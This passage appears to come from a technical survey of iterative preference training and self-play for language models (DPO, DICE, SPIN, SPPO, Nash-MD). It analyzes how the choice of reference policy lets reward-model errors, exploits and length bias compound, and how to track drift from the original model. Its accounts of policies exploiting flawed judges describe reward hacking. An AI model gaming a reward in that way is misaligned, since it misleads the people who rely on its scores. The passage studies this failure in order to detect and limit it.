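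There are two reasons to sample again instead of training longer on the old pairs. One, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), is that the reward model's scores become unreliable at high rewards. The other is that DPO can drive its loss to zero by making each pair's rejected response extremely unlikely, without lowering the probability of a bad response that isn't in the data. As Chen and colleagues point out, if the policy gives such a response 60% of the time, the best response's probability can't exceed 40%, however long training continues. Once the bad response is common, sampling from the current policy brings it into the data.

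### The starting point and the reference are separate choices

Training scripts often load the starting weights and the reference from the same checkpoint, so the two look like one decision. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) specify them separately in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, initializing each round's model from the previous round's model and also using that previous model as the reference in the DPO loss. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a round in which the policy starts from the SFT model and is penalized for KL divergence from it.

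The four combinations differ in what later rounds inherit:

| Start of round t | Reference in round t | Exact optimum | Errors from earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_0 | π_0 | π_0 · exp(r_t/β) | None |
| π_(t−1) | π_0 | π_0 · exp(r_t/β) | Remain only if the round stops early |
| π_(t−1) | π_(t−1) | π_0 · exp((r_1 + … + r_t)/β) | Become part of the reference |
| π_0 | π_(t−1) | π_0 · exp((r_1 + … + r_t)/β) | Become part of the reference |

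The policy a round starts from does not affect the exact optimum, but it matters when the round stops early. When a policy starts at its own reference, every DPO pair's gradient has half its maximum weight. If developers continue from π_(t−1) but keep π_0 as the reference, a pair that the policy already separates by 2 nats relative to π_0 starts at 12% of the maximum when β is 1, and at 45% when β is 0.1. Later rounds then progress more slowly, and a developer could mistake this for a policy that has nothing left to learn. Starting each round from π_0 avoids inherited errors, but the policy has to relearn everything.

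### What people have to supply after a reset

Suppose the labels in round t imply a reward r_t = h + b_t, where h is what people really want and b_t is the labeler's error. With resets, both parts add up across rounds, and how the errors add up depends on the labeler.

When people label new samples each round, they can reject behavior that the last round made common. Relabeling can therefore partly replace a fixed reference, but only for behavior that appears in the samples. If people compare 10,000 pairs per round (20,000 responses), a behavior with a probability of 0.015% still has a 5% chance of not appearing at all. The earlier exploit with a reward advantage of 1 reaches that probability after five rounds, so labelers have about nine more rounds to notice it before it makes up half of all responses. With an advantage of 10, they can catch it only in the batch after the first round, which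 contains about 430 examples. If developers run a second round before anyone labels that batch, the exploit dominates the responses. Relabeling can therefore substitute for a fixed reference only if it happens before every reset.

Relabeling also works only if labelers recognize the behavior as bad. A fixed reference restrains an exploit whether or not anyone notices it, while labelers may reward one that looks like a good answer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of an early assistant, shows that relabeling doesn't make a reward model reliable either. Anthropic trained the best policy it could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, and added the comparisons to the training data. The crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to earlier ones trained on a static dataset, but their ratings during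 training did not match the reward models' predictions. Anthropic also warned that the newer model had about 20% more data and better training settings, so fresh labels don't account for the whole gain.

If developers train a reward model once and never update it, its error adds up in full over the rounds. The people who supplied the comparisons judged responses from an earlier policy, and each round reuses their judgments to score responses they never saw.

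### When the model labels its own responses

The method of Chen and colleagues, called DICE, removes the outside labeler. It starts with a model that has already been through one round of DPO, and uses the reward that this round implies, β · log(π_1/π_0), to rank the model's new responses. The reference for the new round is π_1. If the pairs followed this reward exactly, the next policy would be

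π_2 ∝ π_1 · exp( log(π_1/π_0) ) = π_1 · π_1/π_0.

Each later round on the original pairs repeats the first round's change, so after T rounds, π_T ∝ π_0 · (π_1/π_0)^T. If the first round triples the probability of one response relative to another, five rounds multiply that ratio by 243. At the exact optimum, this is equivalent to resetting the reference under a frozen reward model, and later rounds add no new information about what people want.

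In practice DICE differs from this formula in three ways. It treats the highest-scoring of 16 responses as a certain winner over the lowest-scoring one, which pushes the policy toward the winner more strongly than the formula does. It subtracts a penalty for length. It also mixes in pairs from the first round, which Chen and colleagues call experience replay, to keep the policy from forgetting what it learned from them. The best share of old pairs was 50% for one model and 10% for another. The old pairs come from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the responses, as Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *AIPO*, but Chen and colleagues describe them as human preferences. So both the replayed labels and the implied reward in DICE trace back to GPT-4's scores.

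Self-Rewarding Language Models (Yuan et al., 2024) prompts the model to score its own responses from 0 to 5. Chen and colleagues used the same scoring instructions for a comparison and reproduce them. A response earns a third point for being useful even if it has "elements typically found in blogs or search results", and a fourth only if it is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective. People wrote this rubric, so it is a human influence, but it favors assistant-like text over the kind of writing that pretraining imitates. If the reference policy is reset each round, the policy can keep drifting in that direction.

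A small model is also a weak judge. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model score responses to about 60,000 prompts in this way, and about 80% of the scores were 4 out of 5. Their method instead asks the model for one answer worth 10 out of 10 and another worth less, then treats the first as preferred without scoring either. The lower target rises from 3 to 5 to 9 over three rounds, so the pairs become harder to tell apart.

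### Labelers between people and self-judgment

Some recent systems refresh the labels without asking annotators. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, have DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, mark the steps of new math solutions after each round, and retrain the reward model on those marks. In another run, they label solutions by whether the final answer is correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, take replies that ChatGPT users complained about and pair each with a new response from the current policy, which they treat as preferred. About 12% of the conversations in their data contain a complaint, while only 5% contain a sign of satisfaction. A GPT-4-based method, fitted to conversations that users had rated with thumbs up or down, identifies the complaints.

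The table lists how each system gets its labels and which reference policy it uses. A dash marks a detail that readers should check in the developers' own report or code.

| System | Labeler | Reference in round t | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's iterated online RLHF (2022) | Crowdworkers | — | New rounds about weekly |
| Llama 2 (2023) | People, with 1.5 million open-source comparisons kept in the data throughout | — | — |
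| RLHF Workflow (2024) | A separate reward model | Updated as training proceeds, according to Xu and colleagues | — |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) | The model, by scoring from 0 to 5 | — | Gains for up to 3 |
| DICE (2024) | The model's implicit reward, plus old GPT-4 labels | Previous round's policy | 2, and 3 in an added test |
| Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization (2024) | Answer key | Previous round's model | 4 |
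| AIPO (2024) | PairRM, an existing reward model | Previous round's policy | Varied, usually with 20,000 pairs each |
| Only-prompting method of Xu and colleagues (2024) | The model, by writing a better and a worse answer | Previous round's model | 3 |
| Iterative DPO for math, Tu and colleagues (2025) | Reward model retrained on DeepSeek-V3's marks, or an answer key | The loss names the base model, with no separate formula for later rounds | 3 with the reward model, 6 with the answer key |
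| DRIFT (2025) | User complaints that a GPT-4-based method identified | "Frozen", but the paper doesn't state whether it changes between rounds | 2, and 5 in a longer test |
| TPMM-DPO (2026) | Reward model | Average of all earlier policies | 3 |

The entries for Llama 2 come from *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, and those for Self-Rewarding Language Models come from Chen and colleagues. Most systems from 2024 onward that state their reference policy use the previous round's policy and get their labels from a model, so they have neither a fixed reference nor human labelers. People still have some influence through answer keys, rubrics and whatever the labeling model learned from human text.

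A paper may call its reference model "fixed" without making clear whether it is reset between rounds. *LegalDrill* (2026), on training small models for legal reasoning, calls the reference in DPO the "fixed reference model" and then describes training over T rounds with new data in each. This could mean that the reference is fixed for the whole run or only within each round.

Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization shows how narrow the human contribution can be even when the labels are accurate. Pang and colleagues reward a solution only if its final answer matches the key, without judging the reasoning steps. Accuracy on GSM8K, the task the labels measure, rose from 55.6% to 81.6%. At the exact optimum, correct solutions keep their relative probabilities through all four rounds. Real training shifts them somewhat, and if the style of reasoning drifts away from how people write, neither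 the labels nor a link to π_0 pushes it back.

### Answers that grow longer

The best-documented failure in iterative preference training is growing response length. Shen and colleagues found that the problem worsened with more rounds, and that excessive length could lower scores and prevent further progress. They also ran experiments with only one round of DPO, so resets could not have affected the results. The base model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, and each run used 60,000 pairs. PairRM ranked the responses in every run except the one labeled by GPT-4.

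| Pairs for a single round of DPO | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' responses, labeled by GPT-4 | 20.4% | 1,664 |
| The same responses, ranked by PairRM | 20.8% | 1,623 |
| The model's own responses | 23.7% | 2,198 |
| The model's own responses to prompts it wrote | 26.0% | 2,130 |

Changing the labeler had almost no effect on length, but switching to the model's own responses made answers 35% longer. The problem can therefore start without a moving reference. Shen and colleagues suspect the cause is that the two responses in each pair are too alike. Similarity between the preferred and rejected responses was 0.64 for other models' responses and 0.86 for the model's own, where identical texts score 1. The reward model has difficulty ranking such similar responses, but DPO still trains the policy to distinguish them.

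Resetting the reference each round lets a small preference for length accumulate. Suppose response lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 600 characters, β is 1, and the labeler's reward rises by 0.05 for every extra 100 characters. Between two otherwise equal answers that differ by 100 characters, this labeler picks the longer one 51.2% of the time, a bias that few checks would find. If each round is optimized exactly, the first lengthens the average answer by 180 characters, and the total increase stays there as long as the reference and the reward don't change. Resetting the reference adds another 180 characters every round, or 1,800 after ten rounds. Human labelers wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the bias probably started with annotators who preferred longer answers.

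DICE corrects for length when it builds the preference pairs. Before the correction, the preferred response was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues penalize each character, setting the penalty so that preferred and rejected responses have about the same length. For one 7-billion-parameter model trained only on its own responses, this cut the average answer from 2,570 to 2,109 characters and raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%. Doubling the penalty cut the average answer to 876 characters but lowered the win rate to 14.4%.

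Shen and colleagues instead change how much the reference counts. AIPO takes the reference's log-probability gap between the two responses in the DPO loss, multiplies it by 1 + α, with α above zero, and adds a term that keeps the preferred responses likely. Longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities, so the change favors shorter ones. The same algebra as before gives the exact optimum of the changed loss, without the added term:

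π_t ∝ π_(t−1)^(1+α) · exp(r_t/β).

The exponent 1 + α applies again in every round because the reference is the previous policy. With an illustrative α of 0.1, a response that π_0 makes ten times as likely as another becomes about 390 times as likely after ten rounds, even if the labeler is indifferent between the two. By then, the reward from round one, including its errors, has 2.4 times the weight of the reward from round ten. Old errors therefore grow, whereas they fade under penalties toward both π_0 and the previous policy. The added term counteracts some of this, and Shen and colleagues report better scores at equal length, but the compounding is a reason to monitor the diversity of outputs when using this loss for many rounds.

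### Gains that stop in the second or third round

Chen and colleagues ran experiments that show when progress stops and whether the reference is responsible. They continued training two DPO-tuned models, zephyr-7B-beta and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Two methods used a fixed set of old preference pairs, one with the old reference and the other with a reference reset after each round. Two other methods sampled new responses and used the model itself to label them. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The starting scores were 12.7 for Zephyr and 18.2 for Llama.

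| Labels and reference | Zephyr, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | Llama, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Old pairs, old reference | 13.4 / 5.0 / not run | 20.2 / 21.0 / not run |
| Old pairs, reference reset | 13.4 / 4.6 / not run | 22.3 / 22.5 / not run |
| New responses, model scores them from 0 to 5 | 15.4 / 14.1 / 14.0 | 20.3 / 21.8 / 16.9 |
| New responses, implicit reward (DICE) | 19.0 / 20.7 / 14.0 | 25.1 / 27.6 / 20.6 |

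The top two rows use the same pairs and differ only in whether the reference is reset. Zephyr collapsed in round two with either reference, which Chen and colleagues attribute to stale data and overfitting. Llama did slightly better with resets. On Arena-Hard, a test of technical questions, the second-round order of the two rows was reversed for both models, so the reset had no consistent effect over two rounds. Similarly, resets helped DPO little in Ackermann and colleagues' summarization experiments.

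The labeler differs in the other two rows. The implicit reward was the better labeler in the first two rounds, but both methods did worse in round three than in round one. Chen and colleagues reused the same prompts every round and suspect that new prompts would have helped. They also chose β and the share of replayed pairs based on AlpacaEval 2 scores, which may make the early results look better than they should, although DICE also led on Arena-Hard. A decline in later rounds is common in this kind of work. According to Chen and colleagues, Self-Rewarding Language Models and SPPO improved for at most three rounds, which correspond to two rounds of DICE after its initial DPO.

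Label errors can reach later rounds through the reference as well as through new pairs. The third-round fall in the TPMM-DPO experiment is better evidence for this than most, because the compared runs had the same reward model and the same share of flipped labels but different references. This result doesn't show whether a permanently fixed reference would do better than the merged one.

Refreshing the labels seems to postpone the decline. By retraining the reward model every round, Tu and colleagues kept a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improving. Its average accuracy on four math tests rose from 56.7% before training to 62.7%, 64.0% and 65.8% after the three rounds. A math answer is much easier to check than a conversation, so this doesn't mean that DeepSeek-V3 could keep a chat model improving. Xu and colleagues had to lower the learning rate in rounds two and three, which suggests that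 a model training on its own labels becomes easier to destabilize.

Much of DRIFT's advantage over iterative DPO may come from its pairing of responses rather than from human signals. It pairs each new response with an old rejected one from another model, which keeps the two different enough to learn from. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for five rounds and scored it on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. Iterative DPO peaked in the first round and then declined, while DRIFT rose from a base score of 48.7 to 52.5 in round four and slipped to 51.2 in round five. DRIFT also improved scores in a test on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores, not user complaints, determine which responses are rejected. In that test, the 14-billion-parameter model went from 55.1 to 58.5 and then 59.3 over two rounds, while iterative DPO stayed below its starting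 score.

Shen and colleagues found that many small rounds worked better than a few large ones when the total number of pairs stayed the same. They suggest that training improves because both the reference and the model generating the responses are more recent. Their experiment changes both together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Separating them would take four runs from the same starting model, combining old or new responses with a fixed or moving reference. Comparing human and model labelers as well would take eight. The runs would also have to continue past round three, when the performance of the self-labeling runs began to fall.

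## Training a model against its own earlier versions

Self-play trains a model against itself or an earlier version of itself. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, without any human games. The rules of Go determine the winner, so a program that plays only itself still gets a correct result after each game. No such rules exist for answers to ordinary questions, so human behavior has to enter a language model's self-play through the opponent, the reference policy, the responses in the training data, or the judge that compares responses.

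### SPIN: a moving opponent and a fixed target

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, which needs no judge. It starts from an SFT model and the dataset that produced it. In each round the current policy π_t answers the dataset's prompts, and training treats the dataset's answer y as preferred and the policy's own answer y' as rejected. The loss has the same form as DPO's:

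L = −E[ log σ( β · log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − β · log( π(y'|x) / π_t(y'|x) ) ) ].

*NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a training toolkit that includes SPIN, specifies a hard reset at the end of every round.

To see where this leads, take two possible answers, a and b, to one prompt, and let π_data be the distribution of the dataset's answers. Training sees a as the dataset's answer and b as the model's with a frequency proportional to π_data(a) · π_t(b). It sees the reverse with a frequency proportional to π_data(b) · π_t(a). The loss is lowest when the implied probability of preferring a matches these frequencies, which requires

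β · log( π(a) / π_t(a) ) − β · log( π(b) / π_t(b) ) = log( π_data(a) / π_t(a) ) − log( π_data(b) / π_t(b) ).

One policy satisfies this for every pair at once:

π_(t+1) ∝ π_t · ( π_data / π_t )^(1/β).

SPIN's implied reward is log(π_data/π_t), which is positive for answers that the policy gives less often than the data does and negative for answers that it gives more often. The reward is zero for every answer only when the policy matches the data, so training stops only there. SPIN recomputes the reward each round against the same dataset, so resetting the reference doesn't make a fixed reward accumulate. DICE also resets the reference every round, but at its exact optimum every later round repeats the first round's change.

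Chen and colleagues prove a more general version for any convex, decreasing loss. If the policy already matches the data, swapping the two answers changes nothing, so whatever a new policy gains on one ordering it loses on the other. If the policy doesn't match the data, a model that does has a lower loss when β is small enough. The proof assumes that the network can represent the data's distribution exactly, and it doesn't show that training will reach that distribution.

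For any pair of answers, the formula above implies that a round trained to its exact optimum multiplies the gap between the policy's log-odds and the data's by 1 − 1/β. The gap shrinks if β is above 0.5, and below that it changes sign and grows. At β = 5 it shrinks by a fifth per round, and at β = 1 it disappears in one round. At β = 0.1, if the policy makes one answer twice as likely as it should be relative to another, one such round makes it 512 times less likely than it should be. Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 in every round but the last, so their runs depended on stopping each round long before its optimum.

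Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 50,000 prompts for four rounds. Its average score on six public tests rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16, while another pass of ordinary SFT on the same kind of data lowered the score to 57.23. The gains shrank each round, as expected with a fixed target. However, they also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised β to 5 in the last, which would have shrunk the gains anyway.

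The target responses in this experiment came from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues that OpenAI's Turbo models produced, although the paper describes SPIN's targets as human responses. In one of the paper's examples, the SFT model invented percentages when asked how people in Southampton commute. After two rounds of SPIN, the model began by saying that it did not have access to the latest statistics, much like the dataset's answer. The new answer is more honest, but such disclaimers are also a habit of AI assistants. SPIN pulls a model toward whatever wrote the data, so the model's link to human behavior depends on how closely the dataset reflects that behavior.

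Chen and colleagues note that a fixed target also limits performance, and they suggest a changing target as a way to surpass human performance. That would remove the fixed target that makes SPIN's resets safe.

### SPPO: preferences as a game

Other methods treat a judge's comparison of responses as a game. Let P(y ≻ π) be the probability that the judge prefers response y to a random response from policy π. Two players each choose a policy and try to have its responses preferred. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

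The game allows preferences that no reward model can express. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) describe three groups of people whose combined preferences form a cycle, with two-thirds preferring the second answer to the first, two-thirds the third to the second, and two-thirds the first to the third. The equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, a reward model scores one answer slightly higher, and the policy that maximizes the reward gives only that answer.

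Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, look for the equilibrium with a method called SPPO. In each round, the exact update reweights the previous policy by how often each response beats it:

π_(t+1) ∝ π_t · exp( P(y ≻ π_t) / β ).

With a hard reset every round, the win rates add up as rewards do:

π_T ∝ π_0 · exp( ( P(y ≻ π_0) + P(y ≻ π_1) + … + P(y ≻ π_(T−1)) ) / β ).

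The original reference is only the starting point. The 2024 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes SPPO as Nash learning in which the policy is its own reference.

If the judge prefers one response to each of the others more than half the time, the only equilibrium is to always give that response, however rare it was in π_0. Suppose the judge picks a flawed answer over any ordinary one 90% of the time and is indifferent among ordinary answers. The flawed answer's win rate is then 0.4 higher than an ordinary answer's, whatever the current policy is. With β = 1, each exact round multiplies the flawed answer's odds by e^0.4, or about 1.5. If its probability starts at one in a million, it passes one half in round 35.

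SPPO's guarantee applies only to the average of the policies from all rounds. When preferences are cyclic, the last policy can keep cycling around the equilibrium. The theorem also requires β to grow with the square root of the number of rounds. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds, kept only the last policy, and set β to 0.001. At that value, the loss sets a target of a 100-nat increase in log-probability for a response that wins 60% of the time. One pass over 20,000 prompts per round couldn't get close to such targets, so early stopping limited the drift more than the penalty did.

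The judge in these experiments was PairRM, a frozen 0.4-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences, and human judgment entered only through it. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.1% to 24.8%, 26.9% and 28.5%, and its answers grew from 1,676 to 2,163 characters. The win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 22.9% to 38.8%, and its answers grew much less.

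Wu and colleagues also ran IPO, another preference loss, with the same judge, PairRM. By the third round, the IPO model's answers had grown to 2,760 characters and its length-controlled win rate had fallen to 20.1%, from 23.8% in the first round. A weak judge can miss such a decline. PairRM still preferred the final IPO model to the final SPPO model, which Wu and colleagues attribute to PairRM's preference for longer answers.

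SPPO models also got worse on some tests in later rounds. The Mistral model's average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 66.75 to 66.40 in round three, and Yang and colleagues saw declines on two other tests in their comparison. Wu and colleagues suggest that high-quality SFT annotations could help, which would bring human-written data back into training.

*S-SPPO* (2026) changes the size of the update instead. It adjusts the judge's preference margin between two responses according to how similar they are in meaning. This addresses the problem Shen and colleagues suspected, that a model's own responses are too alike for the judge to rank reliably. The method does not bring π_0 back into the objective.

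### Keeping the original reference in the game

Munos and colleagues keep π_0 in the game by giving both players a penalty. Each player's score is its win rate minus β_2 times its KL divergence from π_0, plus β_2 times its opponent's divergence. The equilibrium of this penalized game is unique and satisfies

π* ∝ π_0 · exp( P(y ≻ π*) / β_2 ).

This is the familiar exponential solution, with the win rate against the equilibrium policy in place of the reward. The limit Δr/β for a fixed reference applies too, and here it needs no assumption about the judge. Against π*, the policy π* wins exactly half the time and π_0 wins at least 0% of the time, so Δr is at most one half and

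KL(π*, π_0) ≤ 1/(2β_2).

At β_2 = 0.1, the equilibrium is therefore within 5 nats of the original reference, and the probability of the flawed answer from the example above levels off at about 55 in a million. At β_2 = 0.03, the limit is 16.7 nats and the probability reaches 38%.

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, reaches this equilibrium step by step. In each round it forms a blend of the current policy and the original reference,

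m_t ∝ π_t^w · π_0^(1−w),

and then reweights the blend by how often each response beats a response from the blend itself. The share w rises over the rounds, from 0 at the start toward 1. Because the penalty on each round's change grows too, later rounds make smaller and smaller changes. Munos and colleagues prove that the last policy converges, with

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8 / ( β_2² · (T + 1) ).

At β_2 = 0.1, this guarantees a distance of 1 nat only after about 800 rounds. The proof assumes that each round is solved exactly and that the model stores a separate probability for every response, which no neural network does.

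*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), or INPO, starts from π_0 and penalizes distance from both the previous policy and π_0. Its exact update is the two-penalty formula with the win rate as the reward. It differs from Nash-MD mainly in its opponent. INPO samples pairs of responses from the current policy, which is simpler than sampling from a blend of two models, and it needs only a label for which response won. INPO uses the last policy because the method also converges without averaging.

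*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) extends this kind of training to whole conversations, and its exact updates also converge to the penalized equilibrium. Munos and colleagues point out that the convergence speed in that proof depends on the smallest probability that the reference gives any response. For long text, that probability is so small that the guarantee has little practical value. Their bound for Nash-MD does not depend on it.

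Another experiment tested how the opponent affects results on a summarization task, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Training penalized every model for moving away from the SFT model, so only the opponent differed. The percentages show how often the judge preferred the model trained against a blend with a 12.5% weight on the SFT model.

| Model it was compared with | Wins for the model trained against the blend |
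|---|---|
| SFT model | 98.2% |
| Model trained against the current policy only | 59.2% |
| Model trained against the SFT model only | 83.7% |

Training against an opponent with a small human-derived share worked better than either extreme. Munos and colleagues used the same training settings for all the models, so the ranking could change if the settings were tuned for each one. Training against a fixed opponent gave a weak result because, as *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) notes, it only ensures that the policy beats that one opponent, and some third policy may still beat the trained policy.

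Keeping π_0 has a drawback when β_2 is small. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which the policies INPO samples from almost never produce the responses it needs to learn from. The number of comparisons INPO needs grows exponentially with 1/β_2. At β_2 = 0.01, even after 1.8 billion comparisons, there is at least a 90% chance that the policy is far from the equilibrium. At β_2 = 0.1, the same bound is uninformative. This problem is a worst case, but the failure resembles coverage collapse.

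Nan and colleagues' remedy, ENPO, trains a separate explorer policy to find responses that reveal weak spots, and the judge compares those responses too. The loss still includes π_0 and adds a term that resembles SFT, but the text in that term comes from the model's own recent samples, not from people. They report that a practical version beat the methods they compared it with on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But if the judge is flawed, an explorer will also find more of the rare responses that the judge overrates.

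### Moving the reference in stages

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, treat the pull of π_0 as an error to remove. They argue that the penalized equilibrium fails to reflect people's true preferences, because the penalty shifts it away from the equilibrium of the game itself. Their method solves the penalized game against a fixed reference, moves the reference to the solution, and repeats. At the end of stage n, the exact solution is

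π_n ∝ π_(n−1) · exp( P(y ≻ π_n) / β ).

They prove that each stage brings the policy closer to an equilibrium of the unpenalized game, and that the policy converges to such an equilibrium over successive stages if the starting reference gives every response some probability. Within a stage, each update shrinks the distance to that stage's solution by a constant factor if the step size is small enough. The guarantee therefore applies to a single final policy, while SPPO's theorem covers only an average of policies.

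When the unpenalized game has one equilibrium, training converges to it from any starting reference, whether or not that reference was fitted to human text. In the earlier example, the flawed answer's probability passes one half after 35 stages at β = 1, exactly as under SPPO. Wang and colleagues are right that the penalty distorts the result if the judge represents people perfectly, but with a judge like PairRM, it also limits the damage from the judge's mistakes.

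### When self-play loses human language

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis et al., 2017) reported an early case of unanchored self-play changing agents' language. Agents with private values for a set of items learned to divide the items by chatting, first by imitating human negotiators. When reinforcement learning then updated both agents to score more points, their messages diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues responded by updating only one agent and keeping the other fixed as the model that imitated humans. They listed producing more varied language without this divergence as future work.

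Two copies of a model can earn full reward with any code that both understand, so the reward doesn't favor English over a private shorthand. Without a reference policy, training can keep any small change that helps the copies coordinate. An agent that negotiates with a frozen model trained to imitate humans has to remain understandable to that model, but it needs only enough English to reach a deal.

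*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) later used the same 5,805 human negotiations and measured the agents' language separately from their scores. It reported perplexity, which is lower when a model gives human text a higher probability, alongside points, agreement rate and diversity. All the agents it compared negotiated with the same simulated partner, which had learned only from the human dialogues.

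Other researchers tried to fix the drift. In 2019, Lee, Cho and Kiela trained one agent to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German, and rewarded only the German. The English drifted. Penalizing English that a language model scored as improbable kept it grammatical, but the best results came from adding a task that tied the English to images, which helped preserve its meaning. In 2020, Lu and colleagues proposed seeded iterated learning, which repeatedly copies a pretrained agent, trains the copy on the task, and then trains the original to imitate the copy's output. This reduced drift and improved task scores. In a follow-up the same year, they found that the method gave human text a lower probability than training that kept mixing in human examples, but that the mixed training could collapse late in the run. Combining the two methods reduced both problems.

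The problem persists with large pretrained models. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) ran a modified version of the negotiation game with language models. Self-play made the dialogues less diverse and did not appear to teach strategic reasoning or negotiation tactics.

Meta's researchers kept the reference policy fixed when they trained AI agents in 2022 for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances. An agent they had trained from scratch by self-play in 2021 adopted a style of play that was incompatible with agents trained on human games. The 2022 agents received a penalty throughout self-play for moving away from the reference policy, which imitated human players. Two of them finished first and third by Elo rating in a 200-game tournament with 62 people.

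### Which component to keep human

Most self-play methods keep at most one of the four components tied to people, and the tie is often indirect.

| Method | Opponent | Reference in each round | What decides which response is better | Where exact training leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Previous policy | Previous policy | The dataset's answer always wins | The dataset's distribution, if β is above 0.5 |
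| SPPO | Previous policy | Previous policy | PairRM | Unpenalized equilibrium, for the average of the policies |
| Nash-MD | Blend of current policy and π_0 | The same blend | A preference model | Penalized equilibrium, within 1/(2β_2) nats of π_0 |
| INPO | Current policy | Previous policy and π_0 | Any judge that can pick a winner | The same penalized equilibrium |
| Magnetic preference optimization | Current policy in the theory | The last stage's solution | A preference model | Unpenalized equilibrium |

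The choice of component should depend on what needs protecting. A fixed reference suits a developer who wants to protect behavior that nobody measures, and the developer can quickly check its strength before the run starts by computing 1/(2β_2). Human-written data offers similar protection on the prompts it covers and needs no judge, but it requires demonstrations, and the model will not learn to do better than the people who wrote them.

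A human judge, or a judge model trained on recent human comparisons, is the natural choice when the model being trained should improve beyond its examples. Such a judge protects only against faults that people notice in the responses they see. An opponent derived from human data helps when the model has to work with people, as in negotiation, but it does not limit total drift if the reference policy is still being reset.

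These choices are easy to combine. A team that runs SPPO with a model as the judge can add a penalty that keeps the policy close to π_0, which turns the update into INPO's, and can include some of SPIN's pairs, which contain human-written answers. Before training, the team should trace each of the four components to its source. If the opponent and reference are recent copies of the policy, the data are its own samples, and the judge was trained on another model's scores, the only direct link to human behavior is the checkpoint the run started from.

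## Measuring how far the model has moved from the original

Developers who reset the reference should log both the per-round divergence, KL(π_t, π_(t−1)), and the cumulative divergence, KL(π_t, π_0), in every round. Training code usually reports only the divergence from the current reference, which returns to zero each time a hard reset copies the policy into the reference. *Scaling Up RL* reset the reference for this purpose. In the earlier example of a policy that outputs one normally distributed number, suppose each round shifts the mean by 0.5.

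| Round | Reported KL at the start | Reported KL at the end | KL from π_0 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 nats | 0.125 nats |
| 2 | 0 | 0.125 nats | 0.5 nats |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 nats | 1.125 nats |
| 10 | 0 | 0.125 nats | 12.5 nats |

The reported curve looks the same in every round, but by round ten the distance from π_0 has grown a hundredfold. Adding up the reported values gives only 1.25 nats, because the distance grows faster than this sum when the steps go in the same direction. Soft updates also produce a misleading curve. The reported value levels off once the moving average trails the policy by a constant distance, so a run can look converged while the weights keep moving at a steady speed.

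### What to save and what to run

1. Before the first round, save π_0's weights, tokenizer and prompt format. Saved samples can't replace the weights, because measuring KL(π_t, π_0) means scoring π_t's new responses under π_0.
2. Choose a fixed set of prompts that training never uses. Include ordinary requests that the reward doesn't cover, since drift there won't show up on the training tasks.
3. Sample several responses to each prompt from π_0 and store them with their log-probabilities. Collect human-written responses to the same prompts.
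4. After each round, sample responses from π_t at temperature 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens. Other settings sample from a different distribution than the one KL describes.
5. Score every response under π_t, π_(t−1) and π_0, and add up the log-ratios over the tokens that the model wrote. Leave out text that came from tools. Zhang and Ba do the same in training, where their loss for the search agent skips the retrieved text.
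6. Log both average divergences with their standard errors, and list the prompts with the largest divergence from π_0.

With 500 prompts and four 500-token responses to each, a developer has to score a million tokens under three models, which takes little compute compared with a round of training.

The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the divergence. In the normal example, the log-ratio varies between samples with a standard deviation of √(2·KL). Two thousand independent samples are therefore enough to estimate a cumulative divergence of 12.5 nats to within about 0.1 nats, but for a per-round divergence of 0.005 nats they give a standard error of 0.002 nats, nearly half the divergence itself. Measuring small per-round divergences takes more samples or a better estimator.

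### Choosing an estimator

Several formulas estimate the same divergence from sampled tokens. For a token drawn from the policy, let w be its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. Researchers call the common estimators K1, K2 and K3:

K1 = −log w

K2 = (log w)² / 2

K3 = −log w + w − 1

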